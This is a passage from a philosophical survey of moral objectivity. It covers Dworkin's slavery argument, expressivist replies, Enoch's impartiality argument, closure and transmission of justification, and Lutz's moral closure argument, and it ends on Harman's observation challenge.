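1. Slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.
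2. If people's disapproval were what made slavery wrong, it would not be wrong if everyone approved of it.
3. So people's disapproval is not what makes slavery wrong.

Some moral judgements fail this test. It may be wrong to wear shoes in a house where the owners mind, but it would not be wrong if nobody minded. Somebody who sorts such cases correctly seems to be using ordinary moral skill. They think about what happens to the slaves, or about why shoes bother people, and do not need a theory of moral properties.

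Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, argues that questions about whether morality is objective are all moral questions themselves. He imagines someone who says that abortion is wrong, then adds that this opinion is objectively true, that it holds universally and absolutely, and that it is part of the fabric of the universe. Dworkin thinks the most natural readings of these additions are moral, though they sound philosophical. People who call something "objectively" bad usually mean that their view of it isn't just a matter of taste, as a dislike of soccer might be. On this reading, calling abortion objectively wrong means that it would be wrong even if no one thought so. Calling it universally wrong rules out exceptions for particular cultures, and calling it absolutely wrong means that nothing ever outweighs its wrongness, not even a threat to the mother's life. Talk about the fabric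 of the universe repeats one of these claims in grander language.

Dworkin's opponents are philosophers who condemn genocide but deny that its wrongness is objective. They claim to judge morality from outside it, so he calls them archimedeans, after Archimedes, who said he could move the earth if he had somewhere to stand. But if "objectively wrong" means "wrong whatever anyone thinks", their denial is itself a moral opinion, and they are not outside morality. Anyone who denies that abortion is objectively wrong, for example, is then saying that there is no moral objection to it in a society that approves of it.

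An archimedean might reply that claims of objectivity also have a purely philosophical meaning. Dworkin considers several candidates for this meaning, including one about what kind of property wrongness is. Rotten eggs are disgusting only because they disgust people, and some philosophers think that genocide is wicked only because of how people react to it. Although this looks like a theory about properties, its most natural form implies that genocide would stop being wicked if people stopped reacting to it that way, which Dworkin considers a controversial moral claim.

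Another candidate is the claim that moral facts cause our moral beliefs. If this means only that the sight of someone in pain makes people think the person's situation is bad, nobody who agrees that pain is bad will object. Archimedeans could reject the claim without taking a moral position only if it meant that wrongness acts on the brain directly, perhaps through special particles, which Dworkin calls "morons". He thinks this is absurd, and he points out that people who condemn abortion would give as their reason that it kills an innocent human being, not that its wrongness acts on their brains.

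Dworkin does not think this protects morality from every doubt. Someone may conclude that nothing is wrong because there is no God, but this assumes that only God's will could make an act wrong, which is itself a view about morality. Dworkin supports this point in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) with what he calls Hume's principle. Lang (2010) explains in *How Far Can You Go with Quietism?* that, according to this principle, purely scientific or metaphysical claims cannot establish what anyone ought to do without a value judgement.

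The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer (2009) similarly argues that moral requirements are strongly objective and that their objectivity is itself an ethical matter. In *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, Kramer (2017) answers the objection that claims about mind-independence cannot be moral because they are compatible with almost any opinion about lying or abortion. He replies that they are very abstract moral claims, and that such claims usually leave particular questions open. For example, "Only suffering is bad in itself" is clearly a moral claim, but it does not settle whether abortion is wrong.

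Dworkin's later book gives an even shorter argument for Step 4. In *Does Metaethics Rest on a Mistake?*, Kalderon interprets Dworkin as holding that anyone who says "Torture is wrong" has implicitly accepted that torture is wrong whatever anyone's attitudes are. If so, nobody could coherently accept Step 3 and reject Step 4. Kalderon doubts that Dworkin has looked at enough evidence about how people use moral language to establish this. The mostly anti-realist answers in Pölzler and Wright's surveys give another reason for doubt. It is safer to rely on the judgement about slavery, because people can make it whatever their words commit them to.

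### How an expressivist reads the same judgement

Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics*, uses a joke to show how strongly people are committed to the objectivity of moral judgements. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. This is funny because spinach would not be yucky to him if he liked it. But nobody laughs when a woman says she is glad she did not grow up among slave owners, because she would then have approved of slavery, and slavery is wrong. Enoch grants that tests like this reveal only a commitment to objectivity. Religious claims are also meant to be objectively true, and this doesn't show that any of them is.

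Expressivists can explain why nobody laughs. People who imagine a society that approves of slavery judge it by the standards they actually have, not those they would have if they lived there. For a quasi-realist like Blackburn, saying that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it expresses disapproval of slavery in every situation, including those in which people approve of it. Someone who objects to shoes in a house only if the owners mind disapproves conditionally. So the test distinguishes two kinds of disapproval, and an expressivist can say that disapproval alone is enough to explain either.

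Even a cruder theory can pass the test. Suppose "wrong" means "disapproved of by us, given the attitudes we actually have". Slavery is then wrong in the imagined society because *we* disapprove of it, whatever its members think, and the second premise of the argument is false. Dworkin objected that a theory of this type still implies that genocide would not have been wicked if human reactions had evolved differently. But a defender can avoid this implication by using people's actual reactions even to judge a world with a different history. The better objection is that slavery is wrong because of what it does to slaves, not because of how anybody feels about it, so the theory gives the wrong reason.

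In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Blackburn treats "What does the wrongness of cruelty depend on?" as a moral question, and thinks the proper answer will not mention our responses. Dworkin thinks that Blackburn cannot say this and still have a theory. To state his expressivism, Blackburn has to make a claim from outside morality, for example that the world contains attitudes but no moral properties. But if attitudes are the only things wrongness could depend on, then in Dworkin's view it must depend on them. And if Blackburn's claim about the world is just another moral remark, he no longer disagrees with realists about anything.

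Blackburn answers that he was never trying to contradict people who call slavery objectively wrong. He wants to explain how judgements whose essential function is to motivate action can take the form of claims that people assert, doubt and argue about. He then accuses Dworkin of inconsistency for complaining that expressivists would have to revise what ordinary people think. If ordinary people think only that slavery is wrong and would be wrong whatever anyone thought, expressivists agree and have nothing to revise. The complaint makes sense only if ordinary people also believe something more metaphysical, which Dworkin denies. Blackburn suggests that Dworkin's article therefore amounts to the moral claim that slavery is wrong.

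Donelson raises a similar suspicion in *The Rorty-Dworkin Debate*. Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist, was famous for renouncing objectivity, and Dworkin attacked him for it. Donelson quotes seven remarks about moral truth and asks readers to guess which of the two men wrote each one. Six are by Dworkin, but they sound like Rorty. Donelson concludes that the two differ mainly in emphasis, and that Dworkin's emphasis is misleading.

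Kramer draws a friendlier conclusion. He thinks expressivism should be a theory of what people do with moral statements, such as coordinating their behaviour, rather than of what the statements mean. His model is H. L. A. Hart, who explained the importance of certain legal rules by asking how people would manage if nobody had the power to identify, change or apply the law. An expressivist of this kind can also insist, on moral grounds, that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks. Kramer thinks this makes quasi-realists full realists, though anyone who expects realism to explain what moral judgements are will disagree.

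The slavery argument is much stronger against a relativist who thinks an act is wrong only if the society in question condemns it. Such a relativist has to say slavery would be all right in the imagined society, and a competent judge has good reason to reject that.

Some theories that make morality depend on people are harder to refute. The constructivist Sharon Street replies to Dworkin in *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It* (2016). *Meta-ethical Disagreements* (Orsi 2020) reports that she agrees with his method and presents her theory of reasons as a rival first-order view, without claiming that it is morally neutral. The judgement about slavery is then one consideration among others. A constructivist might accept it and argue that the people in the imagined society approve of slavery only because they have not seen what follows from their other values. Or she might deny that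 it holds for strange creatures whose values really do all fit with slavery, and argue that this is less implausible than it sounds. Dworkin would have to answer her with moral arguments, and could not dismiss her as an archimedean.

### Can anyone judge morality from outside?

Bloomfield, in *Archimedeanism and Why Metaethics Matters*, thinks that Dworkin needs a standpoint that he says nobody can occupy. Dworkin's claim that there is no position outside morality seems to be a claim about morality as a whole. If he makes it from outside morality, he refutes himself, and if he makes it from inside, he is joining a debate in order to deny that the debate exists. Lang thinks Dworkin can admit to doing a little metaethics, because his point is that morality does not need metaethics to support it.

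Bloomfield's better objection concerns the sentence "There is no right answer to the question of whether slavery is wicked." A bigot might say this because he thinks the considerations for and against slavery are exactly balanced, and he would be expressing a moral opinion. But a relativist who condemns slavery might say the same thing in an argument with a realist, and mean only that no answer is correct independently of a culture. Dworkin looks for a plausible moral reading of each philosophical claim, but finding one does not show that the sentence has no other reading, so we also have to ask what the speaker is committed to.

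Orsi defends Dworkin by describing pairs of people who agree about which acts are right and asking what they could still disagree about. Two utilitarians could agree that an act is right if and only if it maximises pleasure, but disagree about what rightness is. One says it is the natural property of maximising pleasure, while the other says it is a further, non-natural property that the same acts always have. On Dworkin's view their disagreement is only verbal. If one of them instead says an act is right because people would react to it favourably, the two will disagree about what would be right if people reacted differently, which Dworkin would call a moral disagreement.

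McPherson's example of two religious utilitarians seems to fit neither description. Both believe that God necessarily approves of all right acts and no others, but only one thinks that God's approval *makes* the acts right. They agree about every act, real or imaginary, but their disagreement seems to be about more than words. Orsi replies that it is a moral disagreement, because what makes an act right is a moral question, and the answer may affect how much respect or obedience people owe to God. This uses the word "moral" very broadly, since the two believers would give everyone the same advice, except perhaps about what people owe to God.

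Orsi, however, does not think that Dworkin has disposed of metaethics. He notices that Dworkin rejects some theories because of what they would imply about how to argue. Nobody should defend the view that abortion is wrong by citing moral particles. Nor should people assume without evidence, as one kind of realist might, that everyone who disagrees with them has a cognitive defect. A theory of morality can conflict with norms like these even though they are not norms about which acts are right. Orsi thinks that many metaethical disputes, such as the one over Enoch's argument from impartiality, are really about such norms.

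### Tennis, films and dogs

Ruth and Sam want to spend the afternoon together, but Ruth would like to play tennis and Sam would like to see a film. Neither should simply insist; they should flip a coin or take turns. Later they disagree about the way to Ruth's grandmother's house. Ruth knows the roads much better than Sam and is right, so she may insist on her route, and it would be silly to flip a coin. Then Sam suggests an activity that involves causing serious pain to dogs. He sincerely believes there is nothing wrong with it, but Ruth believes it is wrong. She should not offer to flip a coin here either.

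Enoch, who presented his argument in *How Objectivity Matters* and again in his 2011 book, thinks that the disagreement about the dogs therefore resembles the one about the route more than the one about the film. For Ruth and Sam, the argument runs as follows:

1. When people's plans conflict merely because of their preferences, feelings or attitudes, they should step back from these and find an impartial solution.
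2. If moral judgements only expressed or reported people's attitudes, the conflict about the dogs would be a conflict of this kind.
3. So if moral judgements only expressed or reported attitudes, Ruth should accept an impartial solution, such as flipping a coin.
4. But Ruth should not accept such a solution.
5. So moral judgements do not only express or report attitudes.

Lines 1 and 4 are moral claims, and a competent judge may be able to see that they are true. But line 2 is a claim about what would follow from a theory of moral judgement, so the judge's skill can supply only part of the argument.

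Enoch admits that line 1 has exceptions, that these may outnumber the cases in which it holds, and that he cannot say exactly where the boundary lies. He also thinks that people should sometimes compromise about facts, especially when neither side has better grounds than the other. He presents the argument as a case against theories that make moral truth depend on people's responses, not as a case for moral truth. But the judge has already reached Step 3. If there are moral facts and they do not depend on anyone's responses, the judge has most of what Step 4 requires.

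### When should people stand their ground?

In *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, Manne and Sobel doubt that conflicts of preference generally call for compromise. Someone who has two watches and wants to keep them does not have to give one to a person who has none and wants both. Someone who wants Syracuse to beat Cornell at lacrosse does not have to become indifferent because somebody else wants Cornell to win. Ruth and Sam should compromise about the afternoon because both care most about spending it together.

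A moral disagreement can have this feature too. Suppose two people can save a child only by acting together, and each thinks a different method of rescue would be slightly better morally. If they cannot persuade each other, they should flip a coin. Enoch suggests in reply that conflicts of preference always create some pressure towards impartiality, though stronger considerations often hide it. Manne and Sobel see no evidence of such pressure on the lacrosse fan.

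They propose a different principle, that people may stand their ground when it is particularly important that they get their way, whatever the source of the conflict. To test it, they compare conflicts of preference with moral conflicts about similar things:

| Subject | Conflict of preferences | Moral conflict | Manne and Sobel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The afternoon | One friend wants to play tennis, the other to see a film | One thinks they should volunteer at a film society, the other at tennis lessons for troubled youths | They should compromise in both cases |
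| Dogs | One wants to torture a dog for fun, the other to play tennis | One thinks that hurting dogs is fine, the other that it is wrong | The one who objects should refuse in both cases |
| Dinner | Jack finds shrimp delicious, Jill finds it disgusting | Both like shrimp, but Jill thinks that eating it is wrong | Jill may refuse in both cases |

The case of the dog someone wants to torture for fun is the least convincing. Enoch could deny that it is a conflict of mere preferences, because the friend who refuses can say that torture is wrong, even if the would-be torturer knows this and doesn't care. The cases of the volunteers and the shrimp are harder for him. Two people who disagree about which of two good causes is slightly better should surely not behave as if one of them had proposed an atrocity. And Jill's disgust seems a good enough reason to keep shrimp out of her dinner.

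Enoch has tried to find a case that his principle explains and Manne and Sobel's does not. The only two physicians in a town are both grieving, and each would rather not work. Time off is very important to both of them, but neither should insist on it. Manne and Sobel reply that it is even more important that somebody treat the patients. One physician might be so spineless that she would cover all the shifts if the other refused. In that case, they say, the other would be taking unfair advantage of her by refusing, and it is important not to do that. This may be right, but they are now using "important" to cover a great deal of morality.

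Enoch could give a better answer that starts from this last point, and Manne and Sobel anticipate it. If the dog's pain is important only because Ruth cares about it, Sam can reply that he cares about his afternoon, and they are back to a conflict between two people's attitudes. Manne and Sobel concede that a crude subjectivist, who can talk only about what is important *to* somebody, may have trouble answering this. They think more sophisticated opponents of Enoch may be able to say that the dog's pain is important in itself.

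A quasi-realist will certainly say so, and will explain the remark as she does the one about slavery. She can also reject line 2 of Enoch's argument. Ruth's opposition to hurting dogs includes opposition to letting a coin decide whether to hurt them, but her liking for tennis includes no similar opposition. Enoch thinks it would be arbitrary to treat moral attitudes as special in this way without an independent reason. The principle about importance provides one, because it applies to shrimp and disgust as well as to morality.

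A review of *Taking Morality Seriously* suggests that Ruth can refuse to flip a coin and still be impartial, because impartiality requires her to consider the dogs as well as Sam. Stephen Finlay makes a similar suggestion, and Enoch replies that it would turn Sam's opinion into a reason for hurting the dogs, though an outweighed one, when the opinion is no reason at all. The reviewer is not persuaded, because one can think that everyone matters without thinking that all their preferences do.

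Enoch's argument, like the argument about slavery, therefore works best against crude subjectivism. Even if it excluded every theory that makes moral truth depend on responses, it would not show what kind of objective facts there are. Moreso, who defends an argument for the objectivity of morality, finds Enoch's further arguments for non-naturalist realism inconclusive.

### Is metaethics morally neutral?

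Dworkin and Enoch both use moral premises to reach a conclusion about objectivity. No argument of this kind could succeed if metaethics were morally neutral, because any set of moral views would then be compatible with every answer to the question about objectivity. Mackie thought it was neutral. He described first-order moral views and second-order views about the status of morality as "not merely distinct but completely independent", and thought someone could be a sceptic about the status of moral values while taking a firm moral stand, or the other way round.

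It is hard to see how Mackie's claim could be true of his own theory. As Lang points out, Mackie also argued at the second-order level that no positive moral claim can be true. Someone who accepts this can't consistently believe that cruelty is wrong. They may still hate cruelty and try to prevent it, so Mackie's claim is plausible if it is about what people care about and do.

Kramer accepts the objection that Mackie's theory makes every act permissible, so he thinks the theory even has moral implications of its own. Mackie's worry was about properties with "not-to-be-doneness" built into them, and calling an act permissible doesn't give it such a property. So in Kramer's view Mackie had no grounds for denying that acts are permissible. Error theorists might reply that morality does not apply to human acts at all. Jupiter's orbit around the sun, for example, is neither wrong nor permissible,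 because morality does not apply to planets. Kramer answers that worries about strange properties give no reason to think that morality does not apply to people either.

Other metaethical theories may do better. James Dreier argued in *Metaethics and Normative Commitment* (2002) that neutrality depends on what a theory commits people to, not on how one could translate their words. According to Bloomfield, Dreier also worked out a neutral version of the theory that moral properties resemble disgustingness. Bloomfield himself proposes that a metaethical claim is neutral about a moral claim if people can consistently accept or reject either one, whatever they think of the other. For example, people can consistently think that abortion is immoral or that it is not, whether or not they believe that there are mind-independent moral properties.

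By contrast, Jeremy Fantl argued in *Is Metaethics Morally Neutral?* (2006) that no metaethical position is neutral, because each commits people to denying some moral statement.

Both sides can be right about some statements. Abortion is an easy case for Bloomfield, because hardly any metaethical theory implies a view on whether it is wrong. "Slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" is a much harder case, because a simple relativist has to reject it. One could also invent such a conflict for any theory. For instance, relativists have to deny the statement "Relativism is false and torture is wrong", but it would be strange to say they disagree with anybody about torture. Bloomfield accepts that neutrality is a matter of degree and that some metaethical theories may rule out particular moral views.

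A competent judge can do some metaethics just by judging well. If the judge is right that slavery would be wrong in the imagined society, simple relativism is false. But if two theories are both compatible with all the judge's verdicts, skill at making moral judgments can't show which theory is true. Blackburn's theory and traditional realism seem to be such a pair. Bloomfield compares metaethics to a dispute in the philosophy of science. Bas van Fraassen thinks that accepting a scientific theory means believing only that it fits what people can observe, while realists think it means believing that the theory is true. Both sides can accept every result in particle physics, so a physicist who was always right about quarks could still have no idea which side to believe.

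## Whether knowledge passes from the premise to the conclusion

Let us grant that Steps 3 and 4 follow from Step 2, so that if the guard acted wrongly, there must be objective moral facts. Step 5 adds that the judge can discover that there are such facts by thinking it through. This needs a separate argument, because people sometimes know a premise, know that a conclusion follows from it, and still learn nothing by drawing the conclusion.

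### Closure and transmission

According to the principle of closure, whoever knows one claim, and knows that it entails another, is in a position to know the other. So if the judge knows that the guard acted wrongly, and knows that this entails that there are moral facts, the judge is in a position to know that there are moral facts.

It does not follow that the judge could learn Q from P. Wright (2022), in *Closure and Transmission Again*, gives the example of identical twins, Jessica and Jocelyn, who dress alike. Suppose you know that Jocelyn is out of town. You see a girl who looks exactly like Jessica and conclude that she is Jessica, which entails that she is not Jocelyn. You do know that she is not Jocelyn, as closure requires. But you knew this before you saw her, and without that knowledge you could not have told which twin she was.

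Justification transmits from a premise to a conclusion when someone has justification for the conclusion at least partly because they have justification for the premise and know that the conclusion follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) points out that transmission depends on the evidence for the premise as well as on the argument. If the girl shows you a passport in Jessica's name, you can infer that she is not Jocelyn even if you didn't know where Jocelyn was.

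Step 5 requires transmission, which closure does not guarantee. A judge who already had good reasons to believe in moral facts before condemning the guard would satisfy closure without learning anything about moral facts from that judgment.

### Goals and matches

Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, compares arguments like the first two in this table. The third is the judge's.

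| Evidence | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools | He has absorbed a lethal dose | He will soon die |
| Jones kicked the ball into the net and his team-mates cheered | He has scored a goal | A football match is in progress |
| The guard hurt the prisoner badly, for fun | He acted wrongly | There are moral facts |

The risotto is a reason to think that Jones has absorbed a lethal dose, and therefore that he will die. The football argument is just as valid, since nobody can score a goal outside a match. But suppose you are near a film studio and know that the scene is as likely to be staged for the cameras as to be a real match. Then the ball in the net is no reason to think that Jones has scored. If a bystander tells you that the match is real, you can conclude that Jones scored. But it would be absurd to treat the goal as a further reason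 to believe that the match is real, because all your evidence for that came from the bystander.

Even at an ordinary stadium, you know that there is a match from the teams and the crowd, not from the goal. If the linesman had raised his flag, you would have doubted the goal, but you would still have believed that you were watching football.

Somebody who has just read Mackie and Joyce may be in the same position as the onlooker near the studio. She thinks it as likely as not that nothing is morally wrong. She can see how much the guard hurt the prisoner, but on Wright's view this should no longer convince her that the guard acted wrongly. She needs something that does for her what the bystander did for the onlooker, such as a good objection to one of Joyce's premises. If she finds one, she can again conclude that the guard acted wrongly, but that conclusion gives her no further reason to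 believe in moral facts.

Most judges have never read Mackie, so we need a more general test. Wright asks whether someone could be open-minded about the conclusion and still accept that the evidence supports the premise. Open-minded people have no opinion yet and think they have no basis for one, but they are ready to form one if they get evidence. If being open-minded about the conclusion would require them to be open-minded about whether the evidence supports the premise, they cannot learn the conclusion from the argument.

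At first sight the judge's argument passes this test. A birdwatcher who is open-minded about whether there are black swans can learn that there are by seeing one, and she can trust her eyes without settling the general question first. "There are moral facts" seems to generalise from particular wrongs in the same way. A match must be in progress before anyone can score, but it sounds odd to say that moral facts must exist before a guard can do wrong.

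But Wright finds the same failure in Moore's proof of the external world, and "There is an external world" is also a generalisation from things like hands. A more important difference is what the evidence would be like if the conclusion were false. If there were no black swans, the birdwatcher would probably not have seen anything that looked like one, whereas torture might well seem wrong to the judge even if nothing were wrong. Error theorists think this is our actual situation.

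### Pryor's view

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, concedes to the sceptic that perception gives us no certain knowledge of our surroundings, and that all our experiences could be false. But he thinks that if you seem to see a hand, this by itself gives you some justification for believing there is one. You don't first need a reason to believe in the external world. You can lose the justification if, for example, you get evidence that you are dreaming, or evidence that makes it as likely as not that you are. So Pryor can agree with Wright about the reader of Mackie, if her reading gave her evidence that strong. They disagree about a judge who has no opinion.

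Huemer extends this approach to morality. He thinks that a moral intuition is a state in which a moral claim seems true, and that people have some justification for believing whatever seems true to them. If he is right, a judge who had never thought about moral facts could trust the verdict on the guard and learn from it that moral facts exist. An error theorist, who distrusts the verdict, would not be persuaded. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an argument may justify its conclusion without resolving anyone's doubts about it.

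Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, objects that the way an experience feels is not enough to justify a belief. People also need justified background beliefs that experiences of that kind indicate the truth. If the same holds for moral intuitions, people need a reason to think that acts that seem wrong usually are wrong. Anyone who has such a reason already has a reason to believe in moral facts, so Wright's problem returns.

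Roger White has used probability theory to raise another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on transmission describes. His target was the hypothesis that you are a handless brain in a vat, fed with the experience of having hands. A moral counterpart is the hypothesis H that nothing is wrong, but that evolution and upbringing make torture seem wrong to people anyway. Let E be the fact that torture seems wrong to the judge. H predicts E, so P(E | H) = 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

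P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) ≥ P(H).

So the fact that torture seems wrong cannot make H less likely. Suppose the judge initially gives H a probability of 10%, and thinks that if H is false there is a 90% chance that torture would seem wrong. After considering that it does seem wrong, she should give H a probability of about 11%. If torture is wrong, H is false, so she should be at most about 89% confident that torture is wrong. But she was already 90% confident that H was false before she considered how torture seems to her.

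Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* defends Pryor's view against White. Even if White is right, the judge may have another justification for rejecting H. And H is only one way for error theory to be true. If people had evolved to be indifferent to pain, torture might have seemed fine, so the fact that it seems wrong could still count against error theory as a whole. This last point will not help a judge who accepts that people evolved to be horrified by cruelty, because she expects torture to seem wrong whether or not anything is wrong.

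### Learning that wrongness is objective

Step 5 is harder still because it concerns *objective* moral facts. Wright imagines trusting his compass on a mountain ridge in thick mist when someone mentions that the rock is mostly gabbro. This ought to worry him, but he doesn't know that gabbro is magnetic, so he walks on. A judge who has never connected wrongness with objectivity can likewise be sure about the guard while undecided about objectivity. But then she is in no position to infer anything about objectivity from what the guard did.

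If she comes to think, as Mackie did, that whatever is wrong is objectively wrong, she can make the inference. But she must then also accept that if nothing is objectively wrong, the guard did nothing wrong. On Wright's view, a judge who is undecided about objectivity should then become undecided about the guard, so the inference becomes useless to her as soon as she can make it. On Pryor's view, she can still learn from it.

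The argument from a society that approves of slavery does better. Someone undecided about relativism can surely learn something by imagining such a society and judging that slavery would be wrong there. If people had to reject a theory before they could trust their verdict on a counterexample, nobody could refute a theory with one. This favours Pryor, at least where the rival theory is simple relativism. Error theory is harder to refute this way, because its supporters reject the verdict on every case, real or imaginary, and explain why people reach it.

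### Running closure backwards

If knowing P would put you in a position to know Q, and you aren't in a position to know Q, then you don't know P. Sceptics use this reasoning to argue that because you can't know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, you don't know that you have hands.

Lutz (2021), in *The Moral Closure Argument*, defends a moral version. It needs a hypothesis with two parts. The first is error theory, which is not enough by itself, because it does not explain why people would be so badly mistaken. The second part supplies the explanation: evolution, culture and psychology account for all our moral beliefs and feelings. Lutz calls the combination Error-ECP. His own example is killing, but for the judge the argument runs:

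1. The judge does not know that Error-ECP is false.
2. If the judge knows that torture is wrong, then the judge knows that Error-ECP is false.
3. So the judge does not know that torture is wrong.

The second premise relies on closure. If torture is wrong, error theory is false, and so is any hypothesis that includes error theory. Lutz assumes that the judge has made this deduction, as anyone who has followed the dispute will have.

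Lutz supports the first premise by arguing that nothing in the judge's experience is a reason to reject Error-ECP, because everything would seem to the judge exactly as it does now if Error-ECP were true. The conclusion is only about knowledge. Torture may be wrong even if the argument is sound, but nobody would know that it was.

The first premise may sound like the modest remark, which Akhlaghi also defends, that error theory could be true for all we know, but that remark has two meanings. On Akhlaghi's main definition, a claim could be true for all we know if it is consistent with everything we know. Error theory fails this test if anybody knows that torture is wrong, so the remark already implies that nobody knows this. Akhlaghi also allows a weaker definition, on which the evidence need only give the claim a probability above zero. This is too weak for Lutz, because most people could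 accept the remark in that sense and still say they know that torture is wrong, just as they say they know where they parked the car despite a small chance that somebody has stolen it.

### Ways out and what they cost

Huemer refuses to answer arguments against moral knowledge that are special cases of a general scepticism. Lutz replies that some arguments of this form are obviously good. His example is the Reverend Parris of Salem, who believed that Tituba was a witch. Hysteria, superstition and social pressure can explain why there seemed to be witches although there were none. Parris could not rule this explanation out, so he did not know that Tituba was a witch. He could not have defended his claim to know by saying that all such arguments are bad.

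Philosophers who think that a seeming is enough can reject the first premise. They can say that torture seems evidently wrong, so the judge knows that it is wrong and can deduce that Error-ECP is false. But Lutz points out that Pryor and Huemer both accept that evidence for a sceptical scenario can defeat a seeming. Pryor's example is a ticker tape running across the bottom of your visual field with the message that you are a brain in a vat. We have no such evidence that we are brains in vats, but psychologists have collected a great deal of evidence about the origins of moral beliefs.

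This reply is weaker than it looks. The tape would be evidence that your experiences had nothing to do with your surroundings, whereas the psychologists' evidence shows only that moral feelings have causes, which a realist can accept. It doesn't settle whether those causes have anything to do with what is actually wrong, and Lutz himself says that it is no reason to believe that there are no moral facts. Still, realists who answer this way have to explain how feelings with those causes could be a guide to wrongness.

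Others argue that moral facts are part of the best explanation of what we observe. Brad Majors thinks that injustice explains revolutions better than a long list of local grievances does, because revolutions tend to happen in unjust societies whatever the details. Lutz agrees that the explanation needs a general property, but he thinks this property can be purely descriptive, covering how a society treats its members without implying that the treatment is bad. Naturalists may answer that this descriptive property *is* injustice, just as H2O is water. But then the judge has to establish a piece of moral theory to know that Error-ECP is false, and Step 5 was supposed to require only the verdict.

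Reliabilists can say that the judge knows torture is wrong because the judge's way of forming moral beliefs is in fact reliable, even if nothing in the judge's experience shows this. Lutz objects that two people with exactly the same experiences and background beliefs seem equally justified, even if a demon is deceiving one of them. A reliabilist must either deny this or grant that the deceived person is just as rational and say that knowledge requires something more. Lutz thinks the second answer concedes too much, since it implies that experience alone does not rule out deception, but reliabilists never thought knowledge required experience to do that.

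The second premise was also rejected by Fred Dretske, who invented the example of the zebra at the zoo. He thought people could know the animal was a zebra without knowing that it was not a disguised mule. On a related view, people who know something need to have ruled out only the relevant alternatives, and can ignore outlandish ones. Lutz answers that brains in vats are outlandish, but that Error-ECP includes the explanation of moral beliefs that most psychologists who study them accept. If error theory is supposed to be the outlandish part, he thinks the objection is just the Moorean appeal to certainty again.

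A more obvious problem with rejecting closure altogether is that the judge could then say, "I know that the guard acted wrongly, but nobody can know whether anything is wrong." Wright thinks such remarks sound irrational because people who claim to know something commit themselves to the possibility of knowing what follows from it. In 2002 he doubted that closure ever failed. By 2022 he thought it failed for a few very general presuppositions, such as the claim that there is an external world, because they follow from what we know but no independent evidence could support them. He has argued that we may rationally trust such presuppositions without evidence, though he doubts that we know them.

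Morality is not among Wright's examples, but one could treat "There are moral facts" in the same way. The judge would then know that the guard acted wrongly, and Lutz's argument would fail. Step 5 would fail too, because the judge could only trust, and not come to know, that there are moral facts. An opponent would also ask why believers in witchcraft are not entitled to the same trust.

Lutz may not meet his own standards. An argument like his seems to show that nobody knows that the Rocky Mountains will not turn into a giant whale in 2050, since everything we have observed is compatible with their doing so. Lutz answers that we know this by induction, and he thinks we can use induction to justify induction because an argument that begs the question can still be sound. Someone who thinks that we can reject Error-ECP because torture is wrong will want to argue in the same way. Lutz would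 reply that they have to explain why this is the right claim to insist on, but it is not obvious that he has explained this for induction.

### Knowing and knowing that one knows

Even if one of these replies succeeds and the judge does know that the guard acted wrongly, she may not know that she knows it. A small child can know that it was wrong to hit his sister without having any view about what he knows, and an adult can have such a view but be unsure of it. For example, a juror may judge carefully and well but have heard that jurors often condemn people in uniform out of resentment. On a reliabilist view, she may know that the guard acted wrongly but be unable to tell whether she knows it or merely resents him.

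In *Facts and certainty*, a lecture first given in 1985, Wright (2018) discusses a principle that would close this gap for reasonable belief. The principle, which he calls iterativity, is that whenever there is sufficient reason to believe something, there is also sufficient reason available to believe that such reason exists. Wright finds this plausible because people could hardly aim to be rational if they could not tell which of their beliefs they had sufficient reason for.

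Iterativity gives sceptics another argument. The juror's resentment is compatible with the guard's guilt, so closure alone does not require her to rule it out. But if she condemned him only out of resentment, she had no good reason for her verdict. By iterativity, if she has a good reason for the verdict, she also has a good reason to believe that she has one. This second belief entails that she was not moved by resentment alone, so by closure she must have a good reason to believe that too. A philosopher who rejects iterativity can say that her reason for condemning the guard is good even if she has no evidence about her own motives.

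Step 5 requires only that the judge know the guard acted wrongly and that this knowledge pass to the conclusion. Her premise is about what the guard did, not about her knowledge of it. The Moorean argument against error theory is similar. In *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments*, Scarfone notes that its premise is that some things are wrong, whereas Moore's premise against the sceptic was that he *knew* he had hands. The difference is appropriate because error theory is about what exists. Refuting Lutz, by contrast, requires defending the claim that we know torture is wrong.

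In practice the judge is likely to need this second kind of knowledge as well. If she says there are objective moral facts, somebody will ask how she knows, and she will have to say why they should trust her verdict on the guard. She cannot do this by observing that she called the act wrong and that it was wrong. Wright describes a similar mistake, in which someone reads 10.51 on a town clock, concludes that it is 10.51, and takes this to show that the clock is accurate.

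According to Lutz, the moral sceptic Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks nobody can tell whether people have moral knowledge, because nobody can tell whether people must first rule out the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. If he is right, a judge could come to know by reasoning that there are objective moral facts, but be unable to tell whether she had discovered them or assumed them from the start.

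## How realists explain moral knowledge

If the judge knows that the guard acted wrongly, and wrongness is objective, then the judge's verdicts match facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Realists need to explain this match. They disagree about what the judge is responding to. Their explanations also bear on Step 5, because people can respond to something for years without learning what it is.

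### Cats and protons

Gilbert Harman, in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), doubted that moral observation gives anyone access to moral facts. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may think, "There goes a proton." Someone who turns a corner and sees children setting fire to a cat may think just as quickly that this is wrong. We explain the physicist's thought by mentioning the proton, which made the trail, so the thought is evidence for protons. We can explain the other thought by mentioning the burning cat and the observer's upbringing. Harman thought that saying the act really was wrong would add nothing to this explanation, and he concluded that the thought isn't evidence for moral facts.

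Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, states the demand behind this argument more exactly: our belief in a supposed moral fact is credible if and only if that fact explains why somebody holds a moral belief.

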